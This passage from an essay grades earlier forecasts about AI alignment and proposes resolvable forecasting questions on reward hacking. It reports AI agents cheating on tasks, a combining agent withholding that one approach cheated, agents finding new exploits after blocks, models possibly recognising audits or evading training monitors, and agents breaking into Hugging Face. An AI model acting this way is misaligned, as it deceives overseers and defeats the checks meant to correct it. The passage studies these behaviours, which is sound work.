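| Ordinary work decides | To support Barnett on intentions | The charitable grade for patches falls from held to mixed |

Seven of the 14 grades change, although some of the differences in treatment are reasonable. One counterexample can refute Barnett's claim because he wrote "any", whereas Soares only called a story realistic. Soares also said at the time that he was discussing smarter-than-human AI. Barnett can limit his claim about intentions to models trained mainly with RLHF, but he can't limit his forecast about the cauldron that way because he named no method in it.

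Turner's grades don't change. He can't exclude agents from his claim, because he thought transformative AI would quite likely be language models with some added software, which is roughly what these agents are. The commenter's grades don't change either, since the evidence for them already includes both ordinary use and difficult tests.

A total of the original grades isn't worth publishing, because it depends on how we read and count the claims. On the strict reading, two of the pessimists' claims failed and one of the optimists' did. On the charitable reading, two of the optimists' claims held and one of the pessimists' did. The optimists therefore seem to have a narrow lead on both readings. But the cauldron and specification claims are closely related, as are Barnett's two claims, and the lead disappears if we count each pair once. If we then read the pessimists charitably and the optimists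 strictly, the pessimists come out ahead. The optimists had also already used GPT-4 when they made their claims.

### An optimist and a pessimist on the same model

Two of the most careful verdicts from other people were published within three months of each other in 2026, and both discuss Claude Opus 4.5. Leike calls it even more aligned than its predecessors. Greenblatt says he would consider a colleague "pathologically dishonest" if they behaved the way Opus 4.5 and its successor do in his work.

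Leike was worried early in 2025, when he wrote an internal memo at Anthropic about misbehaviour in models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. He now says the memo "didn't age well". His main evidence is automated auditing, in which an AI agent receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another AI then judges the exchange. By this measure, Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 improved on it two months later. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.5.

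The models may have learned to recognise the audits, which would weaken this result. Leike says the researchers found and removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to suspect a test. The resulting model was less suspicious and also less misaligned, whereas we would expect more misalignment if it had only been behaving well for the auditors. He concludes that suspicion of tests has some effect but explains little of the progress, at least in Anthropic's models.

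Leike's method has the great advantage of measuring successive models in the same way, so it can show a trend. But it can't reveal problems the auditing agent doesn't look for, and Leike calls it "very imperfect". Anthropic also uses the results to guide its training, so its models may improve more on the audits than in real use. Anthropic is grading its own products, too, although Leike says other tests and users' impressions agree with the audits.

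Greenblatt relies mainly on long experience with difficult work. In one project, he had several AI agents try different approaches to the same problem and asked another agent to combine them. One approach had got its excellent results by blatant cheating. The combining agent didn't mention this, and he wasted time improving a mixture that included the cheat. When he asked about it, the agent immediately said there had been cheating.

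He guesses that training rewarded the models for seeming to succeed on tasks that are hard to check, and that they picked up habits that make their work look better than it is. He doesn't think they are secretly plotting. He admits that he is "psychologizing" and that he often can't tell bad motives from a lack of ability.

A detailed account like this can reveal problems that a standard test would miss, such as a report that is technically accurate but misleading. It doesn't show how common they are, because Greenblatt didn't keep a systematic count. He also says that his way of working, with agents running unsupervised for long periods on very hard tasks, probably makes misbehaviour more common and more visible. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of it.

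The two verdicts are more compatible than they sound. Leike says Anthropic spent much of 2025 studying hard tasks with no clear right answer and made little progress. Those are roughly the tasks on which Greenblatt thinks misalignment is very likely to persist. Greenblatt gives a 70 per cent chance that the exact problems he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45 per cent chance that they will be almost completely gone. His forecasts apply to tasks that are as hard for future models as his tasks are for today's models, so a company couldn't prove him wrong by testing a new model on the old tasks. The forecasts run until April 2027 and can't be graded yet.

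A better test would combine the two methods. Independent auditors could give successive models long, hard-to-check projects, make the projects harder as the models improve, and have experts look for exaggeration as well as cheating. Greenblatt's experience suggests that the experts would need to know what kind of cheating to look for, because his AI reviewers often missed it otherwise.

People's opinions about the future of alignment are also a poor guide to what they think of current models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by another Anthropic researcher, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Greenblatt thinks enough political will, international coordination and investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent.

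In a 2025 discussion of *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, someone who considers the larger problem unsolved predicted that companies would correct o3's dishonesty "in the very near future without any new ideas". This forecast is typical of optimists, and its grade shouldn't depend on who made it. Leike's audits support the forecast, but METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often counts against it, so the grade is "mixed".

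### Muehlhauser's exercise with Claude

In August 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI until 2015, asked Claude to assess how well some early writing on AI safety had aged. He chose four texts from before 2015:

- an essay that Yudkowsky drafted in 2006
- Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives that advanced AI systems would tend to have
- Bostrom's *Superintelligence*
- a 2013 conversation between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and three others.

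Muehlhauser summarised the verdict on both Yudkowsky's essay and Bostrom's book as mostly right about the shape of the problem but mostly wrong about that of the technology. Claude found that some of Omohundro's drives had since appeared, though in systems quite unlike the ones he expected. It judged Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient participant in the 2013 conversation.

The exercise has some strengths. Muehlhauser asked Claude how accurate each text seemed and which claims were most clearly false, and told it to look for errors in its own findings. Anyone can repeat the exercise cheaply with other texts or another model. The results could also give a human grader a list of passages to check.

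But Muehlhauser said that he hadn't vetted the assessments, so they are a poor basis for a final grade. "Mostly right about the shape of the problem" is also a very broad category. A grader would want to know which sentences Claude based this on, how it interpreted them and what result would have counted against them. Hindsight may also have affected how Claude interpreted the old texts, as it does with people.

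Muehlhauser picked documents that the AI safety community considers significant, and such documents may be better remembered because their forecasts turned out well. Three of the four are by authors who expected serious danger, and he didn't have Claude grade a matching group of texts by sceptics. There is also a conflict of interest, because Muehlhauser took part in the 2013 conversation, as did Dario Amodei, who now runs the company that makes Claude. None of this shows that the verdicts are wrong, but a second grading should use a different company's model and include texts by people who thought the danger was exaggerated.

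### Claims of vindication after July 2026

Muehlhauser introduced his exercise with the Hugging Face break-in, which he said had a lot in common with what people in AI safety had been predicting since the 2000s. Others had already said much the same. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the break-in the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", Alexander (2026), in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, replied that it should have been "the most bog-standard possible expectation" for anyone who had read the literature on AI risk, as Altman had.

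Alexander has a point about the general direction of that literature, but a grader needs a written forecast that the break-in fulfils. The closest in the record is Christiano's expectation of some failures outside the laboratory, which is much less specific than what happened. Hindsight bias may also make the break-in seem more predictable than it was.

The break-in also encouraged people on other sides. The economist Tyler Cowen found it reassuring that the agents had done so little harm. Alexander compared this to learning you have cancer and being relieved that the first symptom is only a mild cough. He thought the incident showed that AI agents will sometimes hack people, and we already know from human hackers how much damage that can do.

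Alexander is right that one mild case is only weak evidence about later ones, but it must be some evidence. If the agents had caused a catastrophe, everyone would have worried more about how severe such incidents tend to be, so a mild result should make us worry slightly less.

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, shared commentary crediting an openly available Chinese model with a heroic defence against OpenAI's agents. According to Alexander, the agents had already taken everything they wanted and left. The Chinese model only helped analyse the records afterwards, and didn't identify the culprit.

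A dramatic event can therefore influence both which texts people choose to grade and the grades they give. One remedy is to choose the texts before the event or by a rule that doesn't depend on it. Another is to remove the event from the evidence and grade everything again. Without the Hugging Face break-in, only one grade in the first table would change. Barnett's strict grade on the cauldron would rise from failed to mixed, because the evidence would still include smaller cases in which agents deleted files or used passwords they had no permission to use.

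## Writing forecasts that can be settled

Much of the difficulty in scoring these forecasts came from missing details that the forecasters could have supplied in a sentence or two. Pessimists claimed that a system barred from one trick will find another, and optimists claimed that AI will do what people mean. The table adds the missing details to each claim, as someone might have written it in 2017 and in 2023, and leaves the forecaster to add a probability.

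| Claim | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, 2017 | Before December 2026, will the developers of any AI system publish a report that they blocked one way of cheating and the system found another? | Yes, by March 2026 at the latest |
| Pessimist, 2023 | Before December 2026, will the developers of a language model block its most common way of cheating and publish counts showing that total cheating fell by less than half? | Disputed, because the best-known cases lack either the counts or a single named exploit |
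| Optimist, 2017 | In November 2026, will the most widely used AI system carry out 95 of 100 everyday requests in a way that the people who wrote them accept? | None, unless somebody ran this exact test |
| Optimist, 2023 | Before December 2026, will an independent study of at least 5,000 real sessions find that AI agents seriously mislead users about their work in fewer than 5 per cent? | Yes, since Transluce's figure was under 2 per cent |

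A clear result isn't always informative. The 2017 pessimist's forecast needed only one case anywhere to come true, so an optimist might also have given it 90 per cent. The 2023 optimist's forecast needed only one favourable study, whatever any others found. The 2017 optimist's question has a sensible threshold but doesn't require anyone to run the test.

Hindsight also helped with the wording. Few people in 2023 would have thought of asking for 5,000 sessions with AI agents.

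### Did other exploits replace the blocked one?

The "yes" for the 2017 pessimist comes from the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team. The report describes training a coding model by reinforcement learning on bugs that people had already fixed in real software projects. An agent could find the fixes in a project's later history, so the researchers removed that history. Later in training, agents began trying to get the same fixes from the public copy of the project online.

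The researchers kept internet access on because agents need it for legitimate work such as installing software. They blocked commands that combined a link to a project with a tool for downloading it, and told the agent what it had done wrong. They then read runs by hand and concluded that the cheating was "effectively eliminated".

The result of the first block was much what we'd expect from Arbital's page on the nearest unblocked strategy, and the second block seems to have worked. But the team didn't report cheating rates from before and after either block, so we can't tell how much of the original cheating the new tricks replaced.

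To measure replacement, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the block and one without. Let N be the share of runs that use the named exploit in the unblocked copy. Let U be the share that use only other exploits in that copy, and B the share that use other exploits in the blocked copy. If the block works completely, then

share replaced = (B − U) / N

Suppose that without the block, 20 per cent of runs use the named exploit and 10 per cent use others. With the block, 16 per cent use others. The share replaced is 6/20, or 30 per cent, and total cheating has fallen from 30 to 16 per cent, a drop of nearly half. If no agent had switched exploits, total cheating would still have been 10 per cent, a drop of two-thirds. An optimist who had bet on a drop of 80 per cent would then have lost, even though the switching that pessimists predict had not happened. A question about this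 hypothesis should therefore set its threshold on the share replaced.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team, does give rates, though for a different model. It compares ordinary training with training in which a monitor flagged suspicious behaviour and reduced the reward for it. On average over three benchmarks, the monitor flagged 37.76 per cent of runs by the ordinarily trained model and 1.31 per cent by the model trained with the monitor, a drop of about 97 per cent. The share of runs that succeeded without a flag rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent.

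These results would settle whether cheating that the monitor can detect falls by 80 per cent. They are weaker evidence about whether new tricks replaced the old ones, because the team counted cheating with the same monitor it had trained the model against. A run that used a new trick the monitor missed would count as an honest success. The team reduced this risk by having an AI reviewer search samples of runs for new tricks, which it then added to the monitor's list.

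Repeated patching also makes forecasts harder to grade, because pessimists can say that the first patch failed while optimists can say that continual patching is a normal part of engineering. A question needs to specify whether developers may add more patches before the final count.

The team's analysis of its training runs also gives the pessimists some support. After the researchers closed several known leaks, agents that still tried to use them solved fewer tasks than average. Agents searched for existing solutions in only 4.32 per cent of runs, but they solved 72 per cent of the tasks in those runs, compared with 60 per cent overall. Cheating was therefore still rewarded only through the routes that remained open, although these correlations were weak.

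The deadline matters too. In January, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) said that the MiMo developers had removed the leaked history and repeatedly confirmed that their model did no reward hacking. In October, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reported a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments with a later model. The developers tightened the restrictions and used an agent to look for remaining loopholes. This doesn't show that the January fix had failed, because the model and training had changed. But a forecast that the problem would stay fixed across new versions would have been right in January and probably wrong by October.

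*SWE-Master* (2026) describes a test in the other direction, in which researchers trained a coding agent with an exploit blocked, then removed the block. If only the block had been keeping a skilled cheater in check, the agent should have solved more tasks without it. It solved slightly fewer, which the researchers attribute to its never having learned to use the exploit well. Optimists can reasonably cite this as evidence that blocking an exploit early keeps an agent from becoming good at using it.

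### The questions people actually asked

Dated public questions about reward hacking seem to be rare. The 2023 *Long list of AI questions* includes one on whether a benchmark that "purports" to score a model's tendency to reward hack would exist by 2025, 2030 or 2040. The answer for 2025 is yes, since Zhong and colleagues published ImpossibleBench that October. But a forecaster could have answered correctly without any idea how models would score on such a benchmark.

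Another question on the same list is whether a leading company will report a model that behaves worse because it thinks nobody is observing it. This is closer to the dispute, though "behaves worse" would cover much more than gaming a task.

More recent surveys have focused on larger harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives highlights from a survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public in May and June 2026. The highlights cover catastrophes, cybercrime, authoritarianism and government restrictions on AI, but not reward hacking. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. That forecast can't settle the argument about specification gaming either, because such an event could come from an ordinary software error or from people using AI as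 a weapon.

In 2023, Barnett tried to settle part of the dispute by offering to bet that AI would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as people do. To accept the bet, an opponent would have had to agree with him on a date for "soon", a set of outcomes to judge and a group of people to compare with the AI.

The commenter who expected RLHF to break down in "highly situationally aware, highly agentic opaque systems" gave no date. Barnett had asked for a prediction that people could check within ten years, so a forecast based on this answer could use 2033 as its deadline. "Highly agentic" could mean that a model completes half of a set of tasks that take a skilled person a week, and "break down" could mean that it cheats on a quarter of them. Situational awareness and opacity are harder to measure, so the commenter could instead announce when a model first meets his description.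 He would have to do so before anyone published results on how often that model cheats.

### Loose rules and tight rules

Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, calls a question ambiguous if nobody can tell what its answer is, and misaligned if the answer is clear but isn't what people wanted to know. Reducing one problem often makes the other worse.

Gil illustrates ambiguity with a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100. As the deadline approached, the bettors had to work out what "regularly", "sells" and "restaurant" meant. One place that might have counted was a company's test kitchen, which had at first given its meat away. The two sides appointed an arbiter, who was still unsure of the verdict after giving it.

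When a market's resolution rules are loose, traders have to predict the judge's decision as well as the events themselves. Manifold's *Does hidden interpolation explain >25% of AI progress?* (2025) is an extreme case. It concerns how much of AI's apparent progress comes from training data that closely resembles the test questions, and it resolves according to what its creator believes at the end of 2026. The creator listed some of his views for traders who wanted to use "a model of me", and gave his current estimate as 35 per cent. A trader could make money by correctly predicting that he would not change his mind, even if the evidence suggested he should.

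Tight rules can give an answer that few people would accept in conversation. Gil describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one in time, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it, so the market resolved "no". In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that killed 75 people. According to Quartz, the betting site Polymarket ruled that the raid was not an invasion, because its rules required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela".

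The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar case within days of closing its survey. One question was about when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The models had already been released, so the order didn't count. Someone who had expected governments to start restricting advanced AI would probably feel cheated, but the criterion covered only initial release, and the institute was right to stick to it.

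People can also change the source that a question relies on. Alexander gives several examples in *Mantic Monday* (2026). Polymarket had a market on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town. Hours before it was due to resolve, the map named in its rules falsely showed the town as captured, and Polymarket resolved the market to "yes". The institute that produced the map later said it had not approved the change, and it dismissed a member of staff. In another market, people bet on which words the cryptocurrency company Coinbase would use on a call with investors, and its chief executive ended the call by reading out the words.

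Developers of AI models have far stronger reasons to influence a result than that chief executive did. A question that depends on the cheating rate a company reports for its own models gives the company control of the evidence. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* discusses a comparable market on whether Maduro would win Venezuela's 2024 election. The market's primary source was official information, even though Maduro was already in power.

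*FrogNano* (2026), a paper on coding agents, has some useful wording for tight rules. Its instructions for an AI judge define reward hacking as any strategy that "raises the measured score without genuinely solving the stated problem". They also cover getting an answer the test was meant to hide and interfering with the measurement. They distinguish reading the future fix, which is cheating, from looking through a project's past changes, which is normal debugging. Confusing the two is the most common cause of false alarms.

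The threshold also needs to specify how far a cheat must get to count. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 20 very long programming tasks. Agents attempted an exploit on 15 of them and got one working on 10, but no exploit earned a reward. The question "Will agents hack this benchmark?" could therefore resolve either way on the same evidence.

The question should also name a benchmark version, because benchmarks change. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) added a new check after every successful attack on its tests. These checks make the tests better, but they might also lower the cheating rate on the next version even if the models behave the same way.

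### Asking a council

Some important questions are hard to reduce to a rule. The *Long list of AI questions* handles many of them with a "resolution council", a group of people who would give their best judgement when the deadline arrives. The council could estimate a figure that nobody publishes, or decide whether a model "behaves worse" when it is unobserved. The list suggests that the council could answer with a probability on the question of whether an AI will persuade someone to commit a crime for the AI's own purposes.

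A council can still settle a question after an unexpected change. If a company renames a product or an evaluator changes its method, sensible people can often agree on what the question was meant to cover. For example, the 2023 list refers to the evaluation project at the Alignment Research Center, which soon became a separate organisation, METR. A council would easily recognise METR as the same project.

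The drawback is that forecasters must predict the council's verdict rather than the event itself. Suppose an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If the council makes the wrong call 10 per cent of the time in either direction, the chance of a "yes" verdict is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 per cent, which is a tolerable difference. But suppose the members lean towards pessimism, so that they always say "yes" when the event happens and also say "yes" 30 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The chance of a "yes" verdict is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44 per cent. More than half of the "yes" verdicts would be wrong, and the pessimist would win many bets because of the council's views.

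A neutral council would be hard to find for this subject, because most people who know enough about reward hacking work for AI companies or for organisations that warn about AI, and many have published an opinion. Each camp could choose one member, and those two could choose a third.

The council should also answer a narrow question. "Did the agent in this run get its answer from a source the task prohibited?" leaves much less room for the members' opinions than "Is reward hacking a serious problem?" It helps to hide the model's name from the members, and to publish a dozen decided examples before anyone makes a forecast. If the members still disagree, they should publish their separate probabilities.

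### Four questions for 2027 and 2028

Pessimists should want their forecasts tested on hard work and on what happens after a patch. Here are two questions for them.

1. Hard tasks in 2027. Will cheating account for at least 10 per cent of apparent successes by leading AI agents on tasks that take skilled people more than eight hours? METR will test agents released in 2027 by at least three of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, combine their results, and publish by 31 March 2028. METR decides what counts as cheating, and failed attempts don't count.

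2. Replacement exploits in 2028. After researchers block a coding model's most common exploit, will other exploits replace at least half of the blocked cheating? A university group accepted by both camps will train an openly available model by reinforcement learning until at least 20 per cent of its runs cheat. It will then make two copies, block the exploit in one, and train both for the same number of further steps, with no other patches. Three reviewers who don't know which exploit the group blocked will examine 500 runs from each copy, using the definition in *FrogNano*. The group will publish the share replaced by 31 December 2028.

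The first threshold is below the rate of at least 16 per cent that METR found in early 2026, so a pessimist who expects the problem to persist should be fairly confident that the rate will stay above it. The second question directly tests the nearest unblocked strategy problem. An optimist could accept it too, because a block that works the first time would be good evidence that simple fixes work.

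Optimists should want tests of ordinary use and of what developers can achieve when they try.

3. Real work in 2027. Will overselling and monitor evasion each reach a severe level in fewer than 1 per cent of real coding sessions? Transluce, or another independent group that both camps accept, will judge at least 5,000 sessions from 2027 by the criteria in its August 2026 study. The sample must include agents from at least three companies, and no user may supply more than 1 per cent of it. The deadline for publication is 30 June 2028.

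4. Clear instructions in 2028. Will at least one model that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI offers to the public on 30 June 2028 cheat on fewer than five of 500 impossible programming tasks? The instructions will tell the model not to cheat and to report any faulty test. An independent evaluator will write the tasks by Zhong and colleagues' method and mix them with 500 similar tasks that are possible. The model must complete at least 70 per cent of the possible ones. The evaluator will publish the results by 31 December 2028.

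The third question requires the rates Transluce found to fall by roughly half, and its limit on each user prevents one unusual programmer from deciding the result. The fourth is demanding, given Claude Mythos Preview's rate of about 20 per cent. Without the possible tasks, a model could pass by declaring every test faulty.

All four questions need rules for what happens if something goes wrong.

Both sides should give the arbiter a copy of the tasks, definitions and judging instructions at the start, so that the arbiter can pass them to another evaluator if the benchmark disappears or the first evaluator stops work. If nobody produces a result within six months of the publication deadline, the question is void and both sides get their money back. The arbiter should publish void questions along with the others.

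Runs in which a model recognises the test still count. The evaluator should also calculate the rate for runs with no written sign of suspicion. If there are at least 100 such runs and their rate falls on the other side of the threshold from the overall rate, the question is void, because the answer depends on whether the model suspected a test. This rule doesn't apply to the third question, which uses real sessions.

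Developers may train against cheating in general, since optimists claim that developers can fix it, but they must not train on the tasks that decide the question. METR should therefore use unpublished tasks for the first question, and the evaluator for the fourth should write the tasks after the model's release. Companies could also train their agents to satisfy Transluce's AI judge, so for the third question people should check a random sample of 200 sessions, including ones the judge passed. If the judge missed enough severe cases to change the answer, their estimate should replace the judge's. For the second question, the reviewers must look for any exploit, including kinds that the group's software can't detect.

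### How opponents can agree on a question

Two people can both expect to gain from a bet if they give different probabilities to the same event. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that exploits will replace at least half of the blocked cheating, and an optimist thinks the chance is 30 per cent. Each writes down a probability without seeing the other's. They agree that whoever has the worse Brier score will pay the other £1,000 times the difference between their scores.

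If the answer is yes, the pessimist scores 0.09 and the optimist 0.49, so the optimist pays £400. If it is no, the pessimist pays £400. Each thinks they have a 0.7 chance of winning, so each expects to gain 0.7 × £400 − 0.3 × £400, or £160. In general, each expects to gain the stake multiplied by the square of the difference between their probabilities. Neither can raise this expected gain by exaggerating, because the Brier score rewards honest probabilities.

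With probabilities of 55 and 45 per cent, each would expect to gain only £10. The opponents should then change the threshold or find another question. If they can't find a question on which they differ much, their disagreement is about something else, perhaps systems that nobody can test yet. This approach might have saved Yudkowsky's side and the commenter named Paul some time when they were looking on Arbital for a proposition to disagree about.

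Each side should write two questions, so that neither chooses all the topics. Each should then check the other's questions for flaws before anyone gives a probability. Gil notes that Polymarket has paid people hundreds of dollars to find flaws in its rules. A small reward could work here too, for outsiders who describe a plausible event that the wording doesn't cover. The arbiter should then rule on those cases in writing.

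The opponents should also write down what they would conclude from each answer. Soares did something similar when he offered Barnett a prediction and warned in advance that it barely tested the ability they were arguing about. If losing the fourth question wouldn't change an optimist's views, or losing the second wouldn't change a pessimist's, they should find a better question before betting money on it.

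Short deadlines make such bets easier to accept. A pessimist who expects a catastrophe can only collect on a bet that settles before it, such as one on the cheating rate in 2028.
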